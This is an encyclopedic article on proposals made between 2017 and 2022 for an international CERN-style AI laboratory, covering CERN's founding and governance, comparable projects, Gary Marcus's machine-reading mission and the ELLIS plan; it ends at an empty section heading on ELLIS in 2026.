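# Calls for a CERN-style international AI laboratory before 2023

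## What CERN is and what an AI version would have to copy

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed AI research laboratory that several governments would fund and govern together. The name refers to the European Organization for Nuclear Research, known by its French acronym CERN, which European states founded near Geneva in the 1950s to build particle accelerators that none of them would pay for alone. Between 2017 and 2022, scientists, think tanks, a government agency and a few AI safety scholars called for such a laboratory. Governments paid for some smaller schemes, but nobody built the laboratory.

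People used the label to mean different things. Some wanted one large building full of researchers and computers, while others wanted a handful of linked institutes. *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018 by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, uses the phrase for a supranational agency that would channel research towards the field's hardest problems. CERN itself is much more specific than any of these, and its history explains much of its structure.

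### How CERN began

Lew Kowarski, a physicist who ran one of CERN's planning groups, attributed its founding to physicists' desire for large equipment and statesmen's desire for visible joint projects in a Europe just out of war. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), he wrote that the need for equipment was obvious by 1947, when a new accelerator in California began to produce discoveries. Around 1950, no European country showed any willingness to pay to keep up.

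The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first public proposal in December 1949, in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne. He suggested a laboratory with more money than any national one could have, and did not mention nuclear physics. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi gave the idea public American support at a conference of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture.

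Governments would spend money on atomic energy, but it also made them secretive. CERN's founders settled on high-energy physics, which studies particles smaller than the atom. It was close enough to atomic energy for its successes to help national programmes, but far enough from uranium fission to avoid military secrets.

Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of natural sciences, then picked a group of physicists himself instead of following the normal procedure of asking each government to send an official expert. The physicists served in a personal capacity, reported directly to Auger, and worked out a plan before any government had to take a position. They proposed building a conventional machine that could start work early and a second machine that would match or beat any accelerator in the world. They also proposed starting with a cheap provisional body that would spend $200,000 to $250,000 over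 12 to 18 months on designs that every member state could use freely.

Eleven governments signed an agreement to create the provisional body in February 1952. It asked for so little money that enough of them ratified the agreement within three months. The council had to choose between four sites: Copenhagen, Arnhem, Longjumeau near Paris, and Geneva. Some experts wanted to build around an existing national centre, and Copenhagen was the main candidate. The council preferred a new and fully international site at Geneva, but left the theorists in Copenhagen for the first few years.

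Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954. Without waiting for the ratifications, the planners moved staff to Geneva, drew up detailed plans and started digging in May 1954. All of this work would have been wasted if too few parliaments had agreed. The large accelerator was ready in November 1959, ten years after de Broglie's message.

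Kowarski credited this speed to a sharply defined and ambitious goal, to scientists' involvement in the organisational planning from the start, and to a modest first stage that could run while lawyers were still working on the full one. He was judging his own project just after it had succeeded, so his account deserves some caution. Still, his point about the goal is hard to dismiss, because governments knew which machine they were paying for.

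### How CERN works

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, last amended in 1971) limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" on high-energy particles and closely related work. It bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. However, a member state may withhold information if it thinks that sharing it would harm its own security.

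Each member state has one vote in the council, which decides most matters by simple majority and budgets by a two-thirds majority. Contributions are based on national income. CERN set total contributions for 2026 at 1.232 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 252 million and Estonia 2 million. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Member states can leave, though the convention barred the founders from leaving for the first seven years. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

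Membership has grown from the original 12 states to 25, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. It stood at 22 when the first AI proposals appeared. CERN's *A Worldwide Lab* reports that at the end of 2016 the laboratory had just over 2,500 employees and 11,821 users, who are scientists employed by universities or institutes elsewhere. This ratio matters a lot for the comparison with AI because CERN's own staff mostly design, build and run the machines, while visiting teams do most of the physics.

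Those teams also bring their own money. CERN pays for accelerators, while national funding agencies pay for most of the experiments that use them. The detectors of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring that is CERN's main machine today, cost about 1.5 billion francs. CERN itself spent 493 million francs on materials for the detectors and their caverns, according to its *The Large Hadron Collider*.

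Users do not have to come from member states either. In 2016 the largest national group, 1,927 people, worked at institutes in the United States, which is only an observer and has no vote. By the end of 2024 the American group had grown to 2,101 and the Chinese group had grown from 209 to 472, according to CERN (2025). This openness has political limits. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the council decided to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse, and the cooperation ended in 2024.

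This arrangement works because particle physicists need an accelerator and cannot each have their own. An older page of CERN's website put the number of visiting scientists at about 10,000, half of the world's particle physicists. They come to use the accelerator. A state that pays its share gives its scientists access to a machine it could not otherwise offer them, and it loses little by publishing the results because nobody expects to profit from discovering a new particle.

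### Three other models

Countries can also share research in ways other than CERN's. The AI proposals drew on three other projects as well, or later readers compared the proposals with them.

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is CERN's closest relative. Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973) reported that EMBL's founders signed their agreement at CERN in May 1973 and modelled it on the CERN convention. They committed themselves for seven years. According to the Portuguese science agency FCT, the United States dominated molecular biology, and prominent European scientists wanted a laboratory like CERN to redress the balance. This motive comes up again in the AI debate.

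But EMBL does not depend on one large machine, and its spending reflects this. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, 67% of expenditure went on staff and 6% on equipment. EMBL has its headquarters in Heidelberg and began with outstations in Hamburg and Grenoble, beside existing large physics facilities. It is now one organisation on six sites. It employs its own researchers, in more than 80 groups, and also runs databases and services for biologists elsewhere. Regular contributions from member states made up 44% of its income of €373.6 million, and much of the rest came from grants and donations.

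ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its treaty in 2006. They contribute mostly in kind, with each member having its own companies make parts of the reactor and shipping them to the site. This keeps the contracts and much of the know-how at home, so it is easier to defend to a parliament than a cheque to a foreign laboratory. But it makes assembly very complicated, and one member's late or faulty part can hold up all the others. ITER is also the only one of the four projects in which rival powers from several continents are full members.

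The Human Genome Project had neither a central laboratory nor a treaty. From 1990 to 2003 public agencies and charities, most of them American or British, paid centres in six countries to share the work of reading the sequence of human DNA. A rule about data held the project together. The leading centres agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to put longer stretches of sequence into public databases within 24 hours, long before any paper appeared.

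In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, two researchers in politics and law, collected comparable costs for three of these projects. They wanted to show how far ordinary scientific megaprojects fall short of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. They put the LHC at about $475 million a year over roughly ten years of construction, the Human Genome Project at $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, and ITER at just under $2 billion a year over 12 years.

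The LHC figure is somewhat low. Ten years at $475 million comes to $4.75 billion, which is close to CERN's cost for materials alone, 4.33 billion francs. Including its own staff, CERN puts the cost at 6.51 billion francs, or about 540 million francs a year over the 12 years from 1996 to 2008. That excludes what outside institutes spent on detectors. The genome figure fits the usual total of about $3 billion for the whole project, after adjustment for inflation. The ITER figure is the least reliable of the three because it is a projection from 2020 and the schedule has slipped by years since.

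| Project | Members | What they share | Cost per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 12 states at first, now 25 | Accelerators near Geneva, open to visiting teams | 1.23 billion francs in contributions (2026); about 540 million francs to build the LHC | Since 1954 |
| EMBL | 10 states at first, now 29 | Research groups, databases and services on six sites | €374 million in income (2025) | Since 1974 |
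| ITER | 7, counting the European Union as one | One experimental reactor, built from parts that members supply | Just under $2 billion (Levin and Maas) | Treaty in 2006; still under construction |
| Human Genome Project | No formal membership; centres in 6 countries | A division of labour and a public database | $400 million in 2020 dollars (Levin and Maas) | 1990 to 2003 |

So a pooled laboratory on the scale of these precedents would cost its members between a few hundred million and two billion dollars a year. That is a lot for a research council but not much for a group of rich states or the largest technology companies. Levin and Maas counted five companies with research budgets above $10 billion a year.

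### AI research in 2017

The first proposals set out to reorganise a field that did not look much like particle physics. A typical university AI group was a professor with some doctoral students and postdocs, working on problems they chose themselves. Nothing in AI required hundreds of researchers to work together, as a particle detector does.

Companies were hiring the best of these people with salaries, data and computers that universities could not match. Many researchers ended up working in both industry and academia. For example, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor, was listed as chief scientist of Uber at a workshop on European cooperation in AI that the British and German national academies held in April 2019. The Royal Society's note of that meeting, *European collaboration in machine learning and AI* (2019), describes finding and keeping skilled people as a key challenge for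 Europe. It makes a weaker claim about computing power, that "some areas of research" might need access to it.

Companies still published most of their results. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, in a paper anyone could read and copy. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips, which a well-funded university group could also have done.

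Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, was therefore not yet the main cost, but it was rising quickly. Levin and Maas cite an estimate of $12 million for the compute to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. This was already more than most university groups could afford, but it equals only about nine days of spending on the LHC, based on the construction cost they give.

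CERN was an awkward model for AI because its founders could point to a machine that physicists needed and no single country would buy. In 2017 the scarcest resource in AI was people, and it was debatable whether the field had any equivalent of the accelerator. The 2019 workshop took correspondingly little from CERN, listing only lessons about coordinating access to infrastructure and training young researchers. It listed the same two lessons for EMBL, along with others about storing datasets and collaborating across several sites.

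### Where proposals could differ

An AI laboratory could borrow some of CERN's features and leave others out, and the proposals made different choices on six of them.

- Members. CERN started with European states and admits scientists from elsewhere without giving their governments a vote. ITER has the United States, China and Russia as full members. A proposal has to settle whether it wants neighbours, allies or everybody.
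- Site. The choice runs from one new campus, as at Geneva, through several sites under one management, as at EMBL, to national centres that stay where they are and coordinate, as in the Human Genome Project.
- Permanent staff. CERN employs mainly the people who build and run the machines and leaves most of the research to visitors. EMBL hires the researchers themselves. In a field where companies were outbidding universities, the second choice means competing on pay.
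- Budget. The size matters, and so do the source and the length of the commitment. Contributions under a treaty that binds states for seven years can carry a long construction project in a way that a competitive grant cannot.
- Publication rules. CERN publishes everything, and the genome centres released data within a day. A laboratory that worked on dual-use AI, meaning systems with both civilian and military uses, might have reasons to hold results back.
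- Aim. CERN's convention limits it to one branch of physics. The AI proposals had much broader purposes, from making AI safe to keeping researchers in Europe, and the broader the purpose, the harder it is to name the thing that members would be paying for.

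## Gary Marcus's 2017 call for an international mission to teach machines to read

In June 2017 Gary Marcus told an audience in Geneva that AI might need a laboratory like CERN. Marcus was a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and had recently sold a machine-learning start-up, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber. He was also a long-standing critic of neural networks, the statistical models behind most of AI's recent progress. Seven weeks later he made the case again in the *New York Times*, this time proposing that the laboratory teach machines to read.

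### The summit in Geneva

Marcus first spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit, held from 7 to 9 June by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions. About 500 people from governments, companies, universities and UN bodies met to discuss how AI could serve the UN's development goals. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) lists CERN among the participating organisations.

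Marcus spoke last in a session on the first afternoon and tried to temper the enthusiasm. According to the rough transcript, ITU's *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017), he said AI had a fighting chance at a task if a person could do it in under a second and somebody could gather an enormous amount of labelled data about it. AI was suited to the board game Go, where a computer can generate as many games as it needs, but not to politics. He also complained that nobody could yet reliably build small machine learning modules and combine them into larger ones, as software engineers do with ordinary software.

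His proposal rested on three claims:

- Intelligence has many components, so building it would take psychologists, neural-network researchers, specialists in older rule-based AI, and experts in security and program verification, all working together.
- AI should be a public good, but a handful of companies were on course to own it. Google was already patenting very basic ideas.
- Neither companies nor universities organised research in a way that would produce the next generation of AI. Companies commercialised the latest discoveries, and academic groups worked too independently of each other.

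TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), a reprint of ITU's own write-up, reports that Marcus described thousands of researchers from more than 20 countries working together at CERN, partly on questions that companies might ignore. "Maybe we need to have a model like that for AI," he added.

Marcus's call was tentative and did not include a specific project. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who chaired an earlier session, had asked the speakers for one detailed problem that everybody could work on. Marcus replied that he did not know which problem to choose for his own research. He wished there were something like Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, to show AI researchers where they could do the most good.

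ITU's *Investments, Economic Aspects and Designing the Future* (2017) records that Marcus repeated both ideas two days later on a panel about collaboration. He added the example of cancer. Solving it, he said, required work that would not happen in companies whose main goal was to sell advertisements, and might not happen in universities either, because academics look for a niche that nobody else occupies. The moderator had asked the panel to imagine looking back from 2030, and Marcus imagined that general AI had made little progress until 2020, when researchers began to collaborate on big science projects.

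Kenny (2017), in *Panellists At UN*, reported that Robert Opp, director of innovation at the UN's World Food Programme, asked who would pay for such a laboratory and whether a government agency had to invest. The attribution to Opp is doubtful. In ITU's transcript, an unnamed panellist asks who would pay before Marcus mentions CERN, and the question concerns AI for the development goals in general. ITU's report credits the point about government investment to Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University. Opp seems to have spoken next and asked who was going to do the work and what their incentive would be. The question of who would pay was therefore probably not a reply to Marcus, but it also applied to his laboratory, and the transcript contains no answer from him.

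Kenny reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, said an AI version of CERN would not need immense spending on equipment, and that Marcus agreed. This was reasonable in 2017, when a well-funded university group could still train a leading language model. But physicists go to CERN mainly to share an expensive machine. An AI laboratory without one would have to attract members with something else, and Marcus offered only the chance to work with people who had different skills.

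The ITU included "CERN for AI" in its list of strategies suggested at the session but did not name anyone to pursue it. Two other proposals were easier to start than a laboratory. Robert Kirkpatrick, who ran the UN's data innovation programme, suggested a global fund for socially useful AI, and Sam Molyneux of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, suggested paying teams of top engineers from technology companies to work on large social problems.

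### The argument in the *New York Times*

The op-ed appeared on 29 July 2017, and Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper based in London, later reprinted it in English. A blog post from the same day, New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017), highlighted the part about funding. But most of the op-ed is about what was wrong with the science, and its case for a laboratory depends on that diagnosis.

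Marcus started from the failures of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Some of the best image-recognition systems could tell dog breeds apart but mistook a pattern of yellow and black stripes for a school bus. He put this down to a lack of top-down knowledge, which consists of models of the world and how it works. Deep learning was good at handling bottom-up knowledge, which comes directly from the senses, like the pattern of light on a retina. He gave the example of his young daughter, who could see her reflection in a bowl of water and know that she was not in the bowl. He argued that a deep-learning system had no theory of the world that would let it tell the reflection from the child.

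Marcus considered reading key to any truly intelligent system. In his account, a machine needs at least three abilities to read. It has to process language, for example by parsing a sentence into words and phrases. It has to represent knowledge, so that it can connect the sentence with what it has learned elsewhere. And it has to infer what the writer implied but left out.

Parsing the sentence "The nurse gave Anna the tablets because she had a fever" shows who gave what to whom, but not who had the fever, because "she" could be either woman. A reader has to infer that Anna was ill from knowing that tablets can treat fevers and that nurses give them to patients.

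Marcus wrote that each of these abilities would take any single university lab a lifetime of work. Companies such as Google and Facebook had the resources, but the pressure of quarterly reports led them to focus on narrow problems like placing advertisements and screening videos. In his view, even Google Translate only matched sentences statistically across languages and did not understand a word of them.

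Marcus envied CERN's thousands of scientists, billions of dollars, "ambitious, tightly defined projects" and practice of sharing results with the world. OpenAI, the largest open effort in AI at the time, had about 50 staff. Marcus concluded that an international mission to teach machines to read could change the world for the better, especially if it made AI a public good.

Marcus's argument is weakest on companies and method. Companies' interest in advertising would not necessarily lead them to neglect reading. A company that runs a search engine or a translation service makes money from machines that handle text well, so Google had an obvious motive to work on the problem. Marcus also assumed that researchers would have to build the components of reading more or less separately and then join them. If one method could learn all of them at once, the main reason for gathering so many specialists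 would disappear.

### What the proposal left out

The op-ed specifies no budget, members, site or form of governance. Marcus did not say whether governments should sign a treaty or whether the researchers should move to one place. He also did not propose an equivalent of the cheap provisional body that CERN's founders first asked governments to fund.

Marcus did answer two of the questions any such proposal faces. The laboratory would share its results and have one aim. That aim is the best thing about the op-ed. Kowarski credited CERN's early speed largely to a sharply defined goal, and a minister can understand "teach machines to read" much more easily than "advance AI". It is still less well defined than building an accelerator, because nobody had a design for a reading machine or an agreed test of whether one worked.

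Marcus wanted the laboratory for the sake of scientific progress and openness. He worried about private ownership, and did not argue in either the talk or the op-ed that AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest he came in Geneva was a cartoon of a robot sawing off the branch it was sitting on. Others at the summit raised larger risks. Russell compared badly specified goals for machines to King Midas's wish, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned about autonomous weapons. Marcus did not use either point to support his laboratory.

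### How the argument travelled

The writer Steven Hill took up the idea in a May 2018 essay for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. *Why we need a CERN for AI* (Hill, 2018) repeats most of Marcus's case in the same order, including the school bus, the small university labs and OpenAI's 50 staff. Hill adds the views of Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who complained that each research group created its own methods, infrastructure and datasets.

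Much of the rest is new. Hill wrote soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had exploited Facebook users' data, and he cited Facebook's algorithms as an example of what commercial AI does to the public. He added rivalry between states. China was publishing almost twice as many AI papers as the United States, and the Chinese company Alibaba was investing $15 billion in AI and quantum computing, far more than the €1.5 billion the European Commission had recently announced for AI. Hill thought this competition was starting to look like an arms race and proposed the laboratory as an alternative.

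However, Hill mentions machine reading only as an example of a problem too big for a university lab, not as the laboratory's mission. His laboratory would do "pure AI science and research" and build a basic architecture that smaller labs could plug into. He also quotes Slusallek's wish for results and datasets to flow to and from industry and encourage spin-offs, which is in tension with Marcus's fear of corporate ownership. The idea now appealed to more people, but it was less clear what the laboratory would make.

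The proposal's geographic scope also changed. In May 2018 Hill wrote about an international consortium, but in November he criticised Germany's new AI strategy and argued for a multilateral approach across Europe. The Indian government's policy think tank adopted the worldwide version of the proposal that same year.

In a 2021 podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, Marcus said he had seen versions of his suggestion taken up without the part he thought essential, a shared mission that rallies many people around one problem or a small set of problems. He now proposed language understanding for medicine as the mission. Researchers publish far more medical papers than anyone can read, and keyword searches only find documents. He wanted a system that could read a report of an experiment, work out whether it had a control group and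 what it had found, and integrate it with another study.

This proposal is better than the one in the op-ed because it names a use that voters care about and describes testable tasks. Its economic argument is also better. Marcus admitted that Google and Facebook had enough money to do whatever they wanted, and said that their priorities were the obstacle. His system would need a large store of machine-readable knowledge that everybody could use but nobody wanted to build alone, and governments often pay for things like that. In this respect his laboratory would have resembled the Human Genome Project, with its public database, more than CERN.

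Marcus's view of the scientific problem had hardly changed. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) set out a path to what he called robust AI, and in the interview he summarised the four ingredients: hybrids of neural networks and symbolic, rule-based methods; large-scale knowledge; reasoning; and models of the situation at hand. He did not believe that companies could build robust AI by training ever larger networks on more text. He accused OpenAI of confirmation bias for plotting only the abilities that improved with scale, and he saw no progress in 60 years on reliably representing meaning for open-ended subjects.

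### What happened to machine reading

Companies advanced machine reading before any international mission did, using the methods that Marcus doubted. Google's researchers published the transformer on 12 June 2017, three days after the summit ended. They had designed it for translation, which Marcus would soon cite to show how little Google's systems understood. In January 2018, less than six months after the op-ed, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score on a Stanford test of questions about Wikipedia passages. The achievement was modest because every answer was a phrase in the passage, so a system could answer many of the questions by matching words.

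GPT-3, released in 2020, was more serious evidence against him. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It had no separate parser, database of facts or rules of inference, yet it could answer questions and summarise documents. Its successors improved quickly, and by 2026 people routinely gave such models whole books, contracts and scientific papers and asked questions about them.

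Medicine is a fair test because Marcus chose it himself. A systematic review collects the studies on a medical question, discards the unsuitable ones, and extracts and combines the results. This is close to the job he described in 2021. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Christian Cao and colleagues (2025) built a system on OpenAI's models to do it. When screening studies, the system kept about 97% of the relevant ones, compared with 82% for the usual procedure with two human reviewers. It extracted data with 93% accuracy, compared with 80% for people. In two days, the researchers used it to reproduce and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, the leading publisher of such reviews, which they estimated would normally take about 12 years of work.

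Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) reported less favorable results the same year. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, they compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the scientists had, even when told to be accurate, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralize. This is dangerous in medicine, where a result from one group of patients can turn into advice for everybody. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither study measures exactly how well machines read today.

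Marcus has replied that such systems produce plausible text without understanding it, which makes them unreliable. The Next Web (2020) showed him getting very bad advice about swallowing hydrochloric acid from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. In the Carnegie Council interview he described asking GPT-3 what happens if a thirsty person adds grape juice to cranberry juice, and getting the answer that the person drinks the mixture and dies. He attributed such failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, saying that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and badly on cases far from it. He kept this view as the models improved. In his later book *Taming Silicon Valley*, quoted in the journalist Leah Hoffmann's introduction to an interview with him, he argued that AI was not on the best path "either technically or morally".

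The complaint about reliability is still partly right, as the overstated summaries show, although the blunders Marcus collected from GPT-2 and GPT-3 are a poor guide to current models. The complaint about understanding is harder to settle, but it matters less here. A government deciding in 2017 whether to fund a reading machine would have wanted to know whether companies would build a useful one anyway, as they later did.

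Marcus could also point out that recent systems search databases and run ordinary computer code while they work, which brings them closer to the hybrids he recommended. He may have been right that neural networks needed help from other methods. However, companies built those combinations too, so even if he was partly right about the science, that doesn't support the case for an international laboratory. In 2021 he expected that Google "might put in some money but maybe not enough", but the leading companies came to spend far more on AI each year than CERN's members spend on CERN.

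His argument about ownership has held up better. He told the Carnegie Council that OpenAI had refused him official access to GPT-3 and that he had to study it using someone else's access. A few companies now control the most capable reading machines and decide who may use them and on what terms, although others release somewhat weaker models for anyone to download. In 2017 Marcus presented the public-good argument almost as a bonus to the scientific one. It would have been a stronger basis for his proposal, because it does not depend on companies failing to teach machines to read.

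## The ELLIS plan for a European machine learning laboratory with several sites

On 24 April 2018, about nine months after Marcus's op-ed, a group of European researchers published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS, with sites in several countries. It would do basic research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Unlike Marcus, who wanted an international laboratory because he thought deep learning was not enough, the researchers wanted one because they thought deep learning worked and Europe was losing the people who understood it.

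Almost 200 researchers wrote the letter, according to Nature's *Europe's AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018). That December, scientists founded a society to pursue the plan. The founders included Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, Cordelia Schmid of the French computing institute INRIA, and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge and Uber.

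The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared the plan with CERN, which European states had created partly to stop their best physicists from leaving for the United States. The researchers who proposed ELLIS modelled it on EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory.

### Why the researchers thought Europe was falling behind

The ELLIS open letter (2018) complained that many of the best laboratories and doctoral places were in North America. Basic research was also moving from universities into companies, which paid more and gave scientists a lot of freedom. Most of the companies doing top research had owners in the United States or China. Europe still had a few internationally competitive groups, but American companies were constantly trying to hire nearly all of their leading people, and each professor who left also stopped training students.

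The researchers saw these companies as a benefit as well as a threat. When an American company opened a laboratory in a European city to hire local talent, it made the city more attractive to students and trained people who later founded start-ups.

The ELLIS plan's proponents wanted the best basic research to happen in Europe, so that Europeans could influence how AI changed the world, and they wanted that research to create jobs there. They believed that free research "independent of industry interests" would achieve both aims. They argued for the plan on grounds of competitiveness and did not discuss accidents, misuse or other dangers of AI.

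Companies anywhere in the world can use published results, so the argument that free research will create jobs in Europe depends almost entirely on keeping the researchers there. Scientists who live in Europe can found companies there and train the next generation.

### A laboratory modelled on EMBL

ELLIS was to be an intergovernmental organisation with a lab at a top academic site in each partner country. Countries outside the EU could join, and the researchers mentioned Switzerland, the UK and Israel. Universities and institutes would lend scientists to the labs or share appointments with them, so that work could begin before ELLIS had hired many people.

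ELLIS would offer permanent jobs, which the researchers considered a major step towards stopping the brain drain. A scientist could join straight after a doctorate, learn within four years whether the job would become permanent, and rise to a rank equal to full professor. Senior recruits would have permanent posts from the start, unless they were on loan from another institution.

In answers added after publication, the researchers said that scientists from other countries would choose the fellows in any given country, and that most members of each selection committee would themselves be ELLIS fellows. They expected this to keep standards equal across Europe and to protect fellows from political pressure by colleagues at home. The rule dealt with a weakness of a laboratory with many sites, since a government that pays for its own lab will be tempted to fill it with its own professors.

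The plan allowed close ties with industry. Staff could divide their time between ELLIS and a company, which would give companies a reason to open laboratories nearby. ELLIS would also appoint part-time fellows who worked mainly for a university or company and normally spent at least a month a year at an ELLIS institute. All staff and fellows could publish their results, with exceptions for projects that part-time fellows carried out with their main employer. The fellows would have to keep those projects clearly separate from their ELLIS work.

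Researchers could also found companies based on their inventions. ELLIS would take a modest share and claim nothing more as long as the company started in a partner country. Founders could take long leave, use the lab's equipment for a while and get legal and financial advice. Under the plan, ELLIS would give up licensing income to help create jobs, which fits the plan's economic aim better than the usual university practice of trying to earn as much as possible from each patent.

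### What the laboratory would have cost

The researchers wanted each lab to reach at least the scale of a major Max Planck institute. They put this at around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that would rise to €30 million during the first ten years. They did not fix the number of labs or describe how the budget would rise. The table illustrates the plan with six labs, the number of sites EMBL has, each with an annual budget that starts at €3 million and grows by €3 million a year.

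| Cost | One lab | Six labs (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | €100 million | €600 million |
| Running costs over the first ten years | €165 million | €990 million |
| Total over ten years | €265 million | €1.59 billion |
| Annual budget from the tenth year | €30 million | €180 million |

CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, and a franc is worth slightly more than a euro. Six full-size ELLIS labs would therefore cost about a seventh as much per year as CERN, and ELLIS would need more than 40 labs to match it. The whole first decade, including the buildings, would cost about what CERN's members pay in 15 months. EMBL is closer in scale, with regular member contributions of about €164 million a year. The ELLIS figures are estimates from 2018, while the CERN and EMBL figures are current, so these comparisons make ELLIS look somewhat cheaper than it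 would be today.

Under the plan, each host country would pay for its own lab's infrastructure and running costs, whereas CERN's members pay into a common budget. The researchers hoped to get money for fellowships and studentships from the EU, host countries, foundations and companies.

A willing government could build a lab without waiting for the others, which made the plan easier to start but also removed one of the main reasons for a treaty. Governments would still need some agreement to guarantee long-term funding and to employ researchers on the same terms everywhere.

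### Talent as the scarce resource

Although they were asking for public money, the researchers said that AI research had "no shortage of funding" and that the difficulty was attracting outstanding scientists. They argued that a laboratory is only as strong as its people, and that the best people attract the rest. American universities and companies had understood this and paid accordingly. In Europe, only a few types of post could compete, such as a Max Planck directorship or a full professorship at ETH Zurich.

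Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the letter's complaint that China and North America invest far more in AI. It makes more sense as a claim about what the existing money could buy. In its later position paper, ELLIS listed the barriers as uncompetitive salaries, heavy teaching duties, rigid rules on working with companies and founding start-ups, and good researchers scattered across different places. A larger research grant does little to remove these barriers. ELLIS even suggested guaranteeing scientists' posts for life without guaranteeing their full research budgets.

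EMBL was therefore a better model than CERN, because ELLIS had to persuade people to take a job, not just to visit and use a machine. Even EMBL's attractive pay might not be enough in machine learning, and the researchers hoped that joint appointments with companies would help make up the difference.

Within a year, ELLIS was also asking for money for computing. Its *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) warned that computing capacity was becoming a limiting factor and was contributing to a decline in Europe's share of top publications. It called for a country the size of Germany to spend €25 million on computing in 2019, and for Europe as a whole to spend about four times as much. The sum was modest compared with the cost of a particle accelerator, but the request weakens the claim that only people were in short supply.

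### The Stuttgart workshop and the search for a model

ELLIS issued this call after the workshop that the British and German academies held in Stuttgart on 3 April 2019, where participants compared several ways of organising European research. Besides EMBL and CERN, the Royal Society listed Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, as a possible model for coordinating research in chosen areas and training young scientists.

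The Royal Society's summary also described newer AI institutes that operated without a treaty. The Vector Institute in Toronto received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from about 40 companies. Cyber Valley, in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, linked a Max Planck institute, two universities and seven companies, and aimed to train up to 100 doctoral students. The Royal Society did not choose between the models and noted that its summary was not an agreed position.

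ELLIS was much more specific. It asked for research programmes costing €2 million a year each, growing to ten programmes, €10 million a year for 200 doctoral students, and €10 million a year for awards to keep new graduates in universities. At full size, the three schemes would cost €40 million a year, little more than the cost of a single institute. ELLIS also asked governments to prepare the large institutes and, in the meantime, to set up smaller "units" at existing institutions.

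The ELLIS plan proposed that willing countries or federal states form a working group for the intergovernmental laboratory. The proposed group resembled CERN's provisional body, but eleven governments had signed up to CERN's, while the only ministers and ministry officials on the Stuttgart participant list came from Baden-Württemberg. ELLIS's position paper, from around 2020, still presents a working group as one of several possible routes to the laboratory.

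### How the laboratory became a network

The researchers had wanted ELLIS to start in 2018 and thought that existing funding structures were too slow, so they began with what they could do themselves. On 6 December 2018 they announced a society at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, in Montreal. ELLIS (2018) listed Audi, Bosch and Siemens among its corporate supporters, along with Amazon, Facebook and Google, which were competing with European universities for the same people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also worked at Google, urged Europe to focus its major AI investments on deep learning, the opposite of Marcus's advice.

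ELLIS modelled its strategy on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had supported a small network of neural-network researchers by giving each fellow 30,000 Canadian dollars a year to spend freely and bringing them together at two workshops. ELLIS credited this network with giving the field a voice and leading to Canada's national AI strategy and three new institutes. It hoped that a European network would have the same effect, and by about 2020 it had set up 11 fellowship programmes. The analogy was imperfect because ELLIS needed several governments to agree with each other, whereas CIFAR's fellows had only one national government to persuade.

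Students in the ELLIS doctoral programme also had supervisors in different places and were to spend a year away from their main site, while universities continued to award the degrees. ELLIS could therefore create a European stage in researchers' careers without becoming a university or employing the students.

ELLIS also invited institutions to become units. Each had to invest at least €1.5 million a year for five years, a twentieth of the annual budget planned for a full institute, and contribute at least €300,000 a year to shared activities. The first group, which included Amsterdam, Oxford, Tübingen and ETH Zurich, committed more than €200 million in total. This was the institutions' own money, and some of it would presumably have gone to AI research anyway. The EU added a €12 million grant for the network.

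### What ELLIS had achieved by 2026

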